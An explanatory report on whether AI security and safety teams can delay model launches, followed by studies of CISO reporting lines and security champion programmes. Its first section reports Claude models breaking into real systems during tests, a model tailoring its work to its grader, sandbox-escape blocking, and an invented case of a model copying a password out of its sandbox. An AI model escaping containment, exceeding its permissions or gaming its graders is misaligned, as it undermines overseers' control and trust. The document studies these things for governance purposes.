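# Where AI security teams sit in an organization and whether they can stop a launch

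## What security and safety teams do before a launch, and the powers they can hold

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, have two teams whose findings can delay a release. The security team, led by the chief information security officer (CISO), protects the company's systems, code and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from intrusion, theft and misuse. The safety team tests whether a model could cause harm, through misuse or through its own behaviour, and builds safeguards such as classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Whether either team can delay a launch depends on the powers the company has given it and on its reporting line, the managers above it who set its budget, priorities and pay.

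The two teams' work overlaps in at least three places. The first is the security of the model's weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards, so the safety team's case for a release depends partly on protections that the security team maintains. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, assesses all its models in its *Risk Report* (2026). The report's chapter on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) has sections on weight security and on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated computing environment).

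The work of security and safety teams also overlaps in test environments. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, because an outside tester's environment had an unintended internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. A security team working alone might have closed the connection and missed the faults in the models. The third overlap is cyber capabilities. When a model can find unknown flaws in software, the safety team has to measure the danger, but the security team can also use the model to test the company's own defences, as Anthropic does when it has models probe its sandboxes.

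A launch puts both teams in conflict with colleagues responsible for release dates, revenue or new capabilities, because testing and repairs take time and engineers. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers off model training and paused most new product features. Colleagues notice a delay immediately but may never see the harm it prevented. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, describes worry about releases at both companies.

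### From training to release

Someone could stop a model at any of five stages, and the public sees only the last two. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, some of which make the release inevitable.

During training, developers save versions of the model, called snapshots, and test them. A stop at this stage means pausing the run or going back to an earlier snapshot. In February 2026 Anthropic rolled back three days of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Staff had noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a sign that it was tailoring its work to its grader. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults.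 Stops like these take up computing and staff time, but they don't break any promises to customers.

Internal deployment comes next, when the developer's own staff and systems use the model before, or without, a public release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the work such models do, including AI research, generating training data and maintaining core infrastructure. A misaligned or compromised model doing this work could insert weaknesses into code or poison the training data of its successors. As *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, companies often improve released products in response to public scrutiny, but internal use draws no such scrutiny.

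The system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview (the report a developer publishes on a model's testing, risks and safeguards) gives an unusually detailed account of a check before internal use. With earlier models, staff could start using a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. This time, Anthropic held the model back from its internal coding agents for 24 hours. Staff from alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen sets of tests and compiled one recommendation. Research leadership reviewed it and lifted the block.

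The check missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only in monitored internal use. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. It said the check missed this behaviour partly because the 24-hour limit pushed testers towards the most blatant failures and the small testing group could not reproduce the variety of real use. The company still judged the exercise worthwhile and said it would repeat it.

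Formal evaluation overlaps with internal use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes testing several snapshots, then basing the final judgement of risk on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Outside testers contribute to the launch decision. A bad result can stop a release at this stage if someone has decided what counts as bad, but deciding that is getting harder. Mythos Preview reached the ceiling of many objectively scored tests, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had to rely on noisy trends and on reports from internal users. When the pass mark is a matter of judgement, the people making that judgement hold much of the power over the release.

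A release decision can include options between a full launch and no launch. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines release protocols as determining whether, how and under what conditions a system becomes available. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive security work, and noted that its safety framework, the published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards, had not required the restriction. It released Fable 5.1 to the public and kept Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser safeguards, for vetted users. A company can also use a model internally without releasing it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Blocking a launch does not reduce the risks of using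 the model internally.

After release, staff watch for misuse and tighten classifiers. They can also withdraw access, unless the developer has published the weights, which can't be taken back. Some findings become public. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and states that the company's general risk reports are three to six months apart.

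### Advice, gates, vetoes and stop-work authority

A company can give a security or safety team powers ranging from a right to be heard to a right to halt work immediately. These powers differ most in what happens when someone more senior disagrees.

| Power | What the holder may do | Who can overrule it | How fast | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory role | Recommend for or against a launch | Whoever decides | At once | None, unless the rules demand a written reply |
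| Launch gate | Hold a release until it passes a set check | Whoever may waive the check or change the pass mark | As soon as that person acts | A waiver leaves a trace; a softer pass mark may not |
| Veto | Block a launch that others want | A named superior, if the rules provide for one | After an appeal | The superior's decision, if the rules require it in writing |
| Stop-work authority | Halt work in progress before any review | Whoever must approve the restart | Only after the halt has taken effect | The reasons for the halt and the terms of the restart |

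Real arrangements mix these powers, so calling a check a gate explains little unless the reader knows who makes the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rules, under which an advisory group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The 24-hour check on Mythos Preview was a launch gate for internal use, but the staff who ran the tests had an advisory role, since research leadership gave the approval.

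Stop-work authority has a longer history in hazardous industries. The US Department of Energy's *Stop Work* (2010), a procedure for contractors at the Hanford nuclear site, lets any employee halt work immediately, without fear of reprisal, if they believe it endangers people, the facility or the environment. Employees may also halt work to clarify instructions. Before work resumes, the supervisor must reach agreement with the employee who stopped it, or with a safety representative if that employee is away, and document any corrective action. If they cannot agree, work stays stopped until company management and the union's safety representative both accept a solution.

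The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management responsibilities and worker rights and responsibilities* requires workers to use their power to stop work in a "justifiable and responsible manner". Under the contract terms in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Stop Work and Shutdown Authority*, only the contracting officer can stop work for ordinary reasons, but any Energy Department employee can stop it in the face of substantial harm or imminent danger. AI agents may act too fast for even this emergency power to work. After the July incidents, Anthropic deployed a classifier that blocks an attempted escape from a test environment and ends the task before alerting a person.

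When a superior overrules a warning, the record matters most. A risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named person to go ahead despite a known remaining risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record of every consequential decision to include who made it, what challenge was raised, and whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored that challenge. They also want evidence that somebody has used or tested the power to stop, because an untried power is only a claim.

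### Four places to put the team

A central, independent team has its own managers and budget, and its head reports to the chief executive or the board, so the manager responsible for the launch date cannot cut its staff or lower its testers' performance ratings. Rosenbacke and colleagues take their standard from NASA, which requires technical, managerial and financial independence for checks on software that astronauts' lives depend on. The three lines model, a corporate scheme that separates managing, overseeing and auditing risk, rests on similar reasoning. However, a central team is further from the model's developers, so it may see the model late and depend on others for logs, access and explanations.

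Security and safety staff inside engineering or research see problems while they are still easy to fix, and they know which tests are weak. But they share a boss with the people whose work they check. Embedding specialists in product teams strengthens both effects. A security champion, for example, is a developer who takes on security duties and links the team to the central security staff. Champions hear about a risky design the week somebody proposes it, but they also have the most to lose by opposing their own team's release.

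A board committee is at the other end of the range. It can overrule the chief executive if the company's rules allow it, and no product manager sets its members' pay. But it meets rarely and works from what management sends it. Companies can combine placements, for instance by having embedded testers report to a central head, though the testers may then get conflicting demands from two bosses.

### Formal and real authority

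*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why the organization chart is a poor guide to who decides. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and tends to lie with the people who have the relevant information.

In their model a superior and a subordinate choose among projects whose payoffs neither knows at first. By investigating, the superior learns the payoffs with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project she likes best. An uninformed one approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, since a blind choice could turn out worse and his favourite has some value for her too. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, although the superior keeps every formal right. Her expected payoff,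 before the cost of investigating, is

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*,

where *B* is her gain from her own favourite project and *α* is the fraction of that gain she can expect from his. A little more investigation is worth (1 − *αe*) × *B* to her. The better informed and more trustworthy she thinks he is, the less she checks.

When the model is applied to a launch, the superior is whoever must approve it, including a safety team with a veto, and the subordinate is the product group that wants to ship. Control shifts towards the product group when the approving team covers too many launches to study any of them properly. It also shifts when a launch is urgent, because in the model a shorter horizon makes approval without a real investigation more likely. Board committees can face a related problem. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the finished annual report usually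 have to rubber-stamp it.

An uninformed veto-holder can still demand evidence. Rubber-stamping follows from the assumption that approval will not, on average, leave the superior worse off. If one of the options would bring a loss, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate supplies evidence that rules that option out. A good launch gate does this by putting the burden of proof on the people who want to ship. It works only with evidence the other side can verify, which the paper calls hard information, so a tester's general impression of a model is not enough.

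The same paper also contains an argument against vetoes. A subordinate who expects his superior to use what she learns against him may do better by keeping quiet, and in the model this happens when their aims are far apart. Product staff could therefore tell a safety team less if it had a veto. This is a theoretical result from a simple model, but a company would have to offset any such loss of information, for example by giving the safety team direct access to test logs.

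A veto that nobody has used is hard to interpret. The team may lack the information to object, or it may be saving its objections for important cases. Product staff may also have dropped plans they expected the team to block. Aghion and Tirole warn that dropping plans in this way distorts any count of overrulings. Rosenbacke and colleagues would instead count the decisions that changed after a challenge. That seems the better measure, though it also misses plans that nobody put forward.

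Where a team sits in an organization can make a difference. In an invented example, a company plans to release a coding model in ten days. In 3 of 200 test runs, the model copied a password out of its sandbox to finish a task.

Suppose the tester works in the product group. Her manager, who is responsible for the launch date, thinks the test is artificial, adds an instruction forbidding the behaviour and lists the result as a known issue. The chief executive has the right to refuse the launch, but she sees no reason to and approves it, because the one-page summary she reads contains no blocking findings.

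If the same tester worked in a central safety team with a veto and direct access to the logs, the manager would be making his argument to someone whose pay he does not set. The team would ask for 200 fresh runs with the new instruction. If the instruction had changed nothing and the failure rate were still 1.5%, about 95 in 100 such batches would contain at least one failure, so a batch with none would be real evidence that the instruction helped. The manager could wait for the results or appeal to the chief executive, who would have to sign a risk acceptance stating the "3 in 200" failure rate to approve the launch.

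As a rough illustration of the formula, suppose the product group knows the facts with probability 0.9, and the person approving the launch learns them independently with probability 0.1 under the first placement and 0.6 under the second. If the product group's effort stays the same, it has real authority in 81% of launches under the first placement and 36% under the second. If the central team loses access to the logs, the second figure rises back towards 81%, even if the rules still include the veto.

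## Whom the security chief reports to: studies of breaches and losses

Moving one tester changed the decision in the invented example, but research on whether placement matters in real companies has mostly studied someone more senior, the chief information security officer (CISO). The CISO usually reports to the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the company's computer systems and is responsible for their cost and uptime and for delivering new ones. Security professionals have argued for years about whether the CISO should report to someone else.

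The research firm IANS and the recruiters Artico Search surveyed 662 CISOs between April and November 2025. Hildreth (2026), in *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever*, reports that 64% report into IT leadership and 36% to business leaders such as the chief executive, the general counsel or the chief risk officer. Only 11% report to the chief executive, according to CSO Online's *It's time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026), which draws on the same survey. CSO Online's *Cybersecurity trends in SEC filings* (2026) found about 48 security chiefs under a CIO in filings from 200 large US companies, with no obvious second most common reporting line. More than 50 of the filings did not make clear whom the security chief reported to.

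Smaller companies are more likely to have the CISO report directly to the chief executive. Among CISOs with executive titles, 35% do so at companies with revenues up to $1 billion, compared with 12% at larger ones, according to IANS's *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025). This difference makes most of the comparisons below harder to interpret.

### The arguments over leaving IT

One argument for moving the CISO out of IT is that companies reward CIOs for savings, uptime and new systems, while the CISO asks for money, outages to install patches and more time before a new system goes live. Brian Levine, a consultant and former federal prosecutor, told CSO Online that having a CISO report to a CIO is like having a fire marshal report to someone who earns a bonus for cutting the number of sprinklers. Zach Lewis, CISO at a health sciences university in St. Louis, imagined a CIO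 refusing a patch because the outage would reduce the CIO's bonus.

Warnings may also change before they reach the chief executive. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in the same article, argues that a CIO can, without any bad faith, filter a warning or reshape it to suit a delivery plan. The chief executive then has no way of knowing what is missing. In a 2021 survey by the professional association ISACA, 61% of CIOs believed their board prioritized cybersecurity, compared with 47% of CISOs, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That gap fits Gogia's account, but CISOs may simply expect more of a board.

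Andy Ellis, a former security chief at the cloud company Akamai, points out that a CISO may have to govern all of a company's technology while the CIO oversees only its internal IT (Kell, 2024, *Why CISOs should report to the CEO*). At a software company, a CISO who reports to the CIO could therefore have a boss with no say over the products.

The case for keeping the CISO in IT is that a CIO can order engineers to install a patch or retire an old server, while a CISO in the legal department has to ask. Flavio Villanustre, CISO at LexisNexis Risk Solutions, warned CSO Online that a forced move to the general counsel or the finance chief could damage the CISO's alignment with IT and backfire, though he agrees that IT's incentives can take resources away from security. IANS adds that IT departments are used to large budgets and have people to manage them, which other departments may lack. Nadeau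 (2023) points out in a blog post for IBM that chief executives may also have less time to meet the CISO.

Aaron Painter, who runs the security vendor Nametag, thinks the reporting line matters less than whether colleagues bring the CISO in early and listen. If he is right, it is hard to tell from comparing companies whether the reporting line affects breaches. Companies that listen to their CISO are probably also more willing to give the CISO a senior boss, so they could have fewer breaches even if the reporting line had no effect.

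### Surveys of losses and breaches

After a massive data breach in autumn 2013, the US retailer Target hired Brad Maiorino to lead its security and had him report to the chief information officer (CIO). In a security newsletter, Stephen Northcutt and Shawn Henry argued that this would weaken him. A third commentator, John Pescatore, replied that reporting to the CIO had no real-world correlation with better or worse security.

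CSO Online's *Maybe it really does matter who the CISO reports to* (2014) answered Pescatore with a survey of more than 9,000 people by the accounting firm PwC and the magazines CSO and CIO. Organizations whose CISO reported to the CIO had 14% more downtime from security incidents and 46% higher financial losses than those whose CISO reported to the chief executive. Losses were lower when the CISO reported to almost any senior boss other than the CIO. The previous year's survey had similar results.

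Company size alone could produce a correlation this large. Suppose that small companies lose $1 million a year to security incidents and large ones lose $5 million, regardless of whom the CISO reports to. Suppose also that 60% of the CISOs who report to a chief executive work at small companies, compared with 30% of those who report to a CIO. Average losses would then be $2.6 million in the first group and $3.8 million in the second, which is 46% higher, even though the reporting line has no effect. The article compares the groups without adjusting for company size, so this explanation remains possible.

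*Five Reasons Why CISOs Should Report To CEOs*, a report sold by the consultancy Forrester, draws on Forrester's own survey. Among respondents at companies where the CISO reported to the chief executive or the board, 19% estimated that they had suffered three to five breaches, compared with 29% where the CISO reported into IT and 27% where the CISO reported to another executive, usually a chief risk officer. On these numbers, leaving IT made little difference unless the CISO reported to the chief executive or the board, whereas in the PwC survey almost any move helped. The Forrester figures also leave out companies with fewer than three breaches or more than five.

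Forrester's budget figures bear more directly on the conflict of interest. Someone higher up challenged the security budget at 25% of companies in the first group and 34% of those where the CISO reported into IT. Most respondents in both groups (83% and 75%, respectively) said they got funding easily, so CIOs don't usually seem to withhold money from security.

Other surveys add little. ISACA found an insignificant difference in confidence about detecting attacks between companies whose security team reported to a CISO and those whose team reported to a CIO, but some of those CISOs may themselves have reported to a CIO. *Data Breaches Less Costly with Strong CISO* (Prince, 2010) describes Ponemon Institute research in five countries, in which the cost per compromised record was 21% lower where the CISO led the response to a breach. Companies with a CISO capable of leading a response probably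 had other advantages too.

### Executives at the top of public companies

Academic researchers have mostly used public records instead of asking companies to estimate their own breaches. The most detailed account is Kwon (2010), in *Essays on Information Risk Management in Electronic Markets*. Kwon searched news reports from 2003 to 2008 for breaches at 1,462 large and mid-sized US companies and found 232. She then used a pay database that lists each company's top five to nine executives to check whether the company had an IT executive in its top management team the year before. She found that 283 companies had such an executive.

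Companies with an IT executive in top management had about 31% lower odds of a reported breach, but the estimate is weak. The logistic regression, a method for estimating how a factor changes the odds of an event, gave a coefficient of −0.37 with a standard error of 0.215. The 95% confidence interval runs from 55% lower odds to 5% higher, so the result is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. Kwon, Ulmer and Wang, in *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches*, report an association in the same direction for the same years.

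Kwon's second outcome was a weakness in a company's internal IT controls, as recorded in the internal-control reports that US law has required of public companies since 2004. The odds of such a weakness were about 52% lower, and this result is statistically stronger than the first. It is also less affected by companies missing their own breaches, because external auditors review the controls.

Neither result is directly about whom the CISO reports to. Kwon's category of IT executive includes CIOs as well as security chiefs, so a company with a highly paid CIO and a CISO three levels further down would count as having an IT executive at the top. She notes that the study does not deal directly with reporting relationships. Her main comparison adjusts for profitability and for how heavily an industry uses IT, but not for company size. If large companies are less likely to have an IT executive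 among their best-paid managers, and more likely to have their breaches reported in the news, size could account for some of the effect.

Kwon also found fewer breaches where IT executives earned more than their colleagues, and more breaches where they changed jobs more often. Some of the pay estimates are too large to believe. One implies that a one-standard-deviation increase in IT executives' bonuses and stock relative to other executives' cuts the odds of a breach by a factor of more than 100 billion. The model behind that estimate is probably unstable.

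A later study points in the opposite direction. Smith, Tadesse and Vincent (2021), in *The impact of CIO characteristics on data breaches*, used hand-collected data on S&P 500 companies and found that those disclosing a CIO were more likely to suffer a breach. The result held after they matched companies on their likelihood of a breach and adjusted for the likelihood of disclosing a CIO. Even so, CIOs are unlikely to be the cause of the breaches. Companies with more valuable data may have more need of a prominent CIO, and matching can only account for differences that the researchers can measure.

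The person in the job also seems to matter. According to a summary by the cybersecurity company Istari, the study by Smith and colleagues linked fewer breaches to CIO traits including technology experience, seats on outside boards and longer service as CIO, and more breaches to long employment at the same company. In *Does CIO risk appetite matter?* (2019), companies with risk-averse CIOs were less likely to suffer a breach, especially if the chief executive was also risk-averse. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* links chief executives' IT expertise to fewer breaches from 2005 to 2017. A CISO who reports to a cautious CIO could therefore be better placed than one who reports to a chief executive who knows little about IT, although none of these studies tested that comparison.

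### Companies reorganize after a breach

A breach can change the organization chart, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Companies that have had a breach are more likely to write oversight of IT into the charter of the board's audit committee, according to the American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance*. *The impact of information security breach incidents on CIO turnover* (2019) shows that chief executives are more likely to leave after breaches caused by system deficiencies or human error. Similar departures among IT executives could explain part of Kwon's finding on turnover, because a company with repeated breaches may keep replacing the person in charge.

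Newly created security posts also make survey results harder to interpret. If a company responds to a breach by creating a CISO post under the chief executive, a survey taken the next day will count it as a breached company with the most senior reporting line. Surveyed three years later, the same company may report a quiet year and look like a success. Forrester takes the lower breach numbers among CISOs under a chief executive as confirmation that major breaches had not prompted the moves, "at least within the last 12 months", but a breach two years earlier could have prompted them.

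Frank's *Board technology expertise and data breaches* covers 70,606 firm-years (one company observed for one year) from 2004 to 2021, with 1,080 confirmed breaches. The arrangements she examined included technology committees, cybersecurity committees and directors with relevant expertise. In a simple comparison, most of them were associated with more breaches. Frank attributes this to companies often adopting them after an incident.

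She then used fixed effects, a method that compares each company with itself in other years and so removes the effect of permanent differences between companies, such as industry. In this analysis, having a cybersecurity committee was associated with significantly fewer breaches. This is better evidence than a comparison between companies, but the same result could appear even if the committees did nothing.

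The sample has about 1.5 breaches per 100 firm-years. A company might have no breach for nine years, have one in the tenth and set up a cybersecurity committee in response. If it then faces the average risk of 1.5% a year for the next eight years, its annual breach rate would be 10% before the committee and an expected 1.5% afterwards, because the breach determined when the "before" period ended. A convincing test would have to separate committees that followed a breach from those set up for some other reason.

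### Better teams find more breaches

Researchers can count only the intrusions that somebody detected and, in most of these studies, disclosed. Suppose two companies each suffer ten intrusions in a year. The first has a strong security team that detects eight, and the second detects four. If both disclose everything they find, the first company appears to have had twice as many intrusions, although the second missed six.

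Better detection can also hide a real drop in intrusions. If the first company's team cut intrusions from ten to seven and still detected 80% of them, it would record 5.6 on average, 40% more than the second company's four. The two companies would look equal only if the first halved its intrusions. The gap widens further if the better team is also more willing to disclose what it finds, because Kwon's count comes from news reports and omits intrusions that stayed secret.

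Detection and reorganization both tend to make a senior security chief look less effective, so they cannot easily explain why Kwon found fewer breaches at companies with an IT executive at the top. They may even have hidden a larger benefit. Company size and good management can have the opposite effect, making a senior chief look more effective. Nobody has measured these biases well enough to say which is larger, so the studies do not establish that changing whom a CISO reports to prevents breaches. They also don't support Pescatore's claim of zero correlation.

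A stronger test would need a change in the CISO's reporting line that the companies did not choose. If a law forced companies above a certain size to move the CISO out of IT, researchers could compare companies just above that size with those just below it, before and after the law took effect. They could also hire testers to attempt the same number of intrusions at every company and count how many succeeded and how many the security team caught.

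### New data from company filings

Since the end of 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required public companies to describe in their annual reports how the board and management oversee cybersecurity, which gives researchers a new source of data on reporting lines. In *From Oversight to Resilience*, Varghese and Bui (2026) are using a language model to extract each CISO's reporting independence and capability from these filings. They plan to relate both to the company's ability to respond to incidents and to what happened after breaches. The project has no findings yet, but it addresses the reporting line more directly than Kwon's study did.

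The filings may not be a reliable way to judge a company's governance. In *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, Haapamäki and Sihvonen analysed 3,440 filings from 2024 and found large differences in length, repetition and detail. Past incidents and material weaknesses in IT had no influence on these differences, and they concluded that companies still use discretion in what they reveal. A careful company may keep its filing vague because attackers can read it too, so a researcher who treats vagueness as poor governance could misclassify that company.

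Extracting data by machine introduces errors of its own. Derek Dye, who did the count of 200 companies for CSO Online in May 2026, had two language models read the same filings, then used one of them to settle any disagreements between the two. This step changed 10% to 30% of the entries, depending on the question. The reporting line was also missing or unclear for more than a quarter of the companies, and those companies may differ from the rest.

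### Breach counts and launch decisions

None of these studies recorded whether a CISO delayed a release or changed what went into it. Breaches are a poor substitute, because a CISO might stop three dangerous launches in a year and still suffer a breach through a stolen password, while another with no influence over products might have no breaches. Two studies looked at business results instead. *Chief Information Security Officers on Top Management Teams* examines innovation, and *Impact of Security Management Activities on Corporate Performance* (2025) examines outcomes such as sales at 545 companies. These results also don't show what happened when a CISO objected to a particular product.

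To measure that, a researcher would need a record of each release's planned and actual dates, what the security team asked for and what the company changed. The researcher could then count the decisions that changed after a challenge, as Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed. The same record could be used to check whether CISOs who report to a chief executive win more of their disputes or merely have them in front of a more senior person.

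Professional advice suggests that many CISOs have only an advisory role, wherever they sit in the organization. IANS tells them to explain a risk clearly and take a personal position, but to accept that business leaders decide whether to take the risk. Kell reports that a reputation for saying "stop" may be keeping CISOs out of senior posts, because chief executives do not like to hear "no" about a new venture. If so, the CISOs who get those posts could be the ones least inclined to block a launch.

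Workload also limits their influence. Hildreth reports that in the 2025 survey of 662 CISOs, 52% said their responsibilities were no longer fully manageable. An overworked CISO may have formal authority over a release but too little time to use it.

The debate about CIOs also fits frontier AI developers imperfectly, because their chief executives are responsible for products and revenue too. Having the CISO report to the chief executive instead of the CIO removes a manager who might soften bad news, but it leaves the CISO's pay and budget with someone who may want the launch even more than the CIO did. It also doesn't bring the CISO any closer to the engineers building the product. Microsoft has tried to close that gap with deputy CISOs, and other companies try to close it with security champions.

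## Security champions in development teams: what the studies measured

Companies appoint security champions from among their developers mainly because they have too few specialists to put one in every team. In *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, Weir, Migues and Williams analysed 12 years of data on 211 companies from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), an industry survey of software security. The median company had 800 developers and the median central security group had six people, or roughly one for every 133 developers. Companies needed a central security group to take part, so the shortage is probably worse elsewhere.

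For *Challenges in Developing Secure Software*, Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025) interviewed 19 experts from 12 companies about the German software industry. They found that a lack of skilled staff worsened other problems, such as complexity and unsuitable processes. According to an account published by Agile Alliance (2020), development teams at Visma, a Norwegian software company, were small, managed themselves and had no security specialists. Visma decided that a compliance-driven programme would not suit such teams and tried to make security part of their routine instead.

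### How a programme works

Some security champions volunteer, and managers assign others. The share of BSIMM companies whose central security group looked for candidates itself fell from 22% in 2012 to less than 1% in 2020, perhaps because enough engineers were volunteering. Beckers, Martin and Ozmore, writing for the industry group SAFECode, advise against choosing a product owner (the person who decides which features a team builds next) or anyone else who already has several roles.

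The new champion then needs training. Beckers and colleagues list secure development, threat modelling (working out how an attacker could abuse a design), handling known vulnerabilities, and soft skills such as resolving conflicts. They think the role should be full-time or close to it, but many companies give champions much less time. At the Norwegian consultancy Bouvet, champions contribute as much as they have capacity for. Forrester's *Four Things You Should Know About Security Champions Networks (But Probably Don’t)* describes champions struggling to fit the role around their main job, and advises companies to agree on a time commitment at the start.

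During design, the champion asks what an attacker could do with a proposed feature and gets security work onto the team's schedule. Once there is code, the champion reviews it, or makes sure somebody runs the scanning tools and can interpret the results. Beckers and colleagues also expect champions to translate between the developers and the central security team. Developers may take criticism better from a champion than from a visiting specialist. According to *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (2021), a review of earlier research, developers are less likely to see a teammate as an outsider holding them up.

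If the team rejects the champion's advice, the champion can take the problem to the central security team and to management. Suppose a payments team plans to log full card numbers to make debugging easier. The champion suggests logging only the last four digits, which would take an afternoon to build. If the team lead refuses, the champion can ask the central team to intervene. The lead has a reason to settle the matter then if the central team can block the launch, but he can refuse again if it can only advise.

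### Interviews with champions

*Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects* (Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of a single programme. It draws on a survey of 73 champions and 11 interviews at Visma. Volunteers and assigned champions differed in their motivation and in how they described their tasks. The company had trouble with onboarding, communication and training. The findings don't show whether teams with champions shipped fewer flaws.

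Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea (2021), in *Privacy Champions in Software Teams*, interviewed 12 people who promoted users' privacy in their development teams. Most of them also had a formal role in privacy or security. Ten of the 12 saw design and code reviews as good opportunities to promote privacy, and some thought reviews worked better before development than after it. One engineer said that more private versions of a feature never get built after development because the team has moved on. Another said his company had far fewer fights during implementation after it started reviewing specifications earlier and more consistently.

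The interviewees had reasons to think well of this work. Tahaei and colleagues looked for people whom others would nominate as champions, so they were unlikely to hear from those who had tried the role and given it up. They also warn against generalizing from their counts. One person at one company reported the drop in fights, which could mean either better designs or less determined reviewers.

In *Security Champions Without Support*, Sasse, Wichmann and colleagues (2023) studied a programme at a large e-commerce company using OWASP SAMM, a model for rating the maturity of a company's software security practices. A maturity rating can show that a team has started reviewing its designs, but those reviews may still miss the flaws that matter.

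### Fixing flaws without changing habits

The most concrete figures on flaws come from a team that had no champion. For *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?* (2016), Türpe, Kocksch and Poller followed 37 people at a large software vendor for a year. Consultants spent two months trying to break into the team's product, a web dashboard, and reported 56 vulnerabilities, 24 of them critical. A month after delivering the results, the consultants ran a three-day workshop for 23 team members.

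The developers fixed 4% of the vulnerabilities before the workshop and about 77% in the two months after it. The rest took more than four months. These figures reflect actual repairs, since the researchers had access to the team's issue tracker, but they don't show that the workshop caused them. Türpe and colleagues say the timing could also reflect the release cycle, and they had no second team for comparison.

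The team's habits hardly changed. Six to ten months after the workshop, the researchers interviewed 14 team members, who said they were more aware of security but could not name specific changes to their work. None could identify a security expert in the team or anyone responsible for the product's security. One of the seven subteams had added a few general security questions to its checklist. *Can Security Become a Routine?* (Poller and colleagues, 2017), which apparently describes the same team, concluded that the team had dealt with the vulnerabilities in a separate phase for stabilizing the product, while feature development went on as before.

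Management had wanted fewer open vulnerabilities, and the developers achieved that. Nobody counted the flaws that a better design would have avoided, and developers did not expect credit for preventing them. "If we did not do it, nobody would notice," one said. Türpe and colleagues note that the team lacked a "security buddy", a role similar to Microsoft's security advisors. A champion might have filled that role, but one whose managers cared only about features could have ended up in the same position as the rest of the team.

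Charles Weir of Lancaster University and colleagues had more encouraging results with short workshops. *Light-touch Interventions to Improve Software Development Security* (Weir, Blair and colleagues, 2018) describes work with one commercial team and argues that less than two days of a facilitator's time, plus half a day of the team's, can significantly improve its security. For *Interventions for long-term software security*, Weir, Becker and colleagues ran workshops at three organizations and interviewed participants before, immediately afterwards and a year later. They found lasting improvement, including in teams with little or no security experience. *How far are German companies in improving security through static program analysis* (2022) reports that another trial, covering eight teams over four months, also found the activities helpful for teams without security experts.

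The three-organization study has a longer follow-up than most research on developers, but its evidence of what changed is weaker than in the study by Türpe and colleagues. Its researchers ran the workshops themselves and evaluated them through interviews, and participants may be generous to people who have just helped them. Türpe and colleagues also read the team's wiki and issue tracker, where a change in habits should have left traces, and found almost none.

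Managers' attitudes could also explain why some workshops last and others don't. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on privacy in software development, notes that workshops proposed by Weir's group rely on a supportive team leader. If the same is true of champions, they depend on a manager they may later have to oppose.

### The 25% figure from BSIMM

Companies that sell security products and training often quote BSIMM, sometimes using outdated figures. Madou, of the training company Secure Code Warrior, had been telling audiences that companies employ two application security specialists per 100 developers. In *What security practices do 300,000 developers really do?* (Madou, 2017), he acknowledged that this had not been true since the survey's fourth edition and that the figure was 1.6 in the eighth. This ratio measures how many specialists companies have for their developers, but it doesn't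 show how many they need.

Freeman (2023), in *BSIMM14*, a blog post for Synopsys, which ran the BSIMM survey at the time, reports that companies with a security champions programme scored on average 25% higher than those without one. She describes this as a "measurable impact" of the decision to have a programme.

The score counts a company's security activities, such as publishing a security policy or hiring outside testers. Assessors interview about 20 people at the company and decide which of more than 100 activities it carries out. They do not count vulnerabilities. Weir, Migues and colleagues explain in *Infiltrating Security into Development* that companies are assumed to fix their flaws and get no credit for doing so. A score 25% higher therefore means that a company does more things that should improve security, but it is not direct evidence that the company's software is safer.

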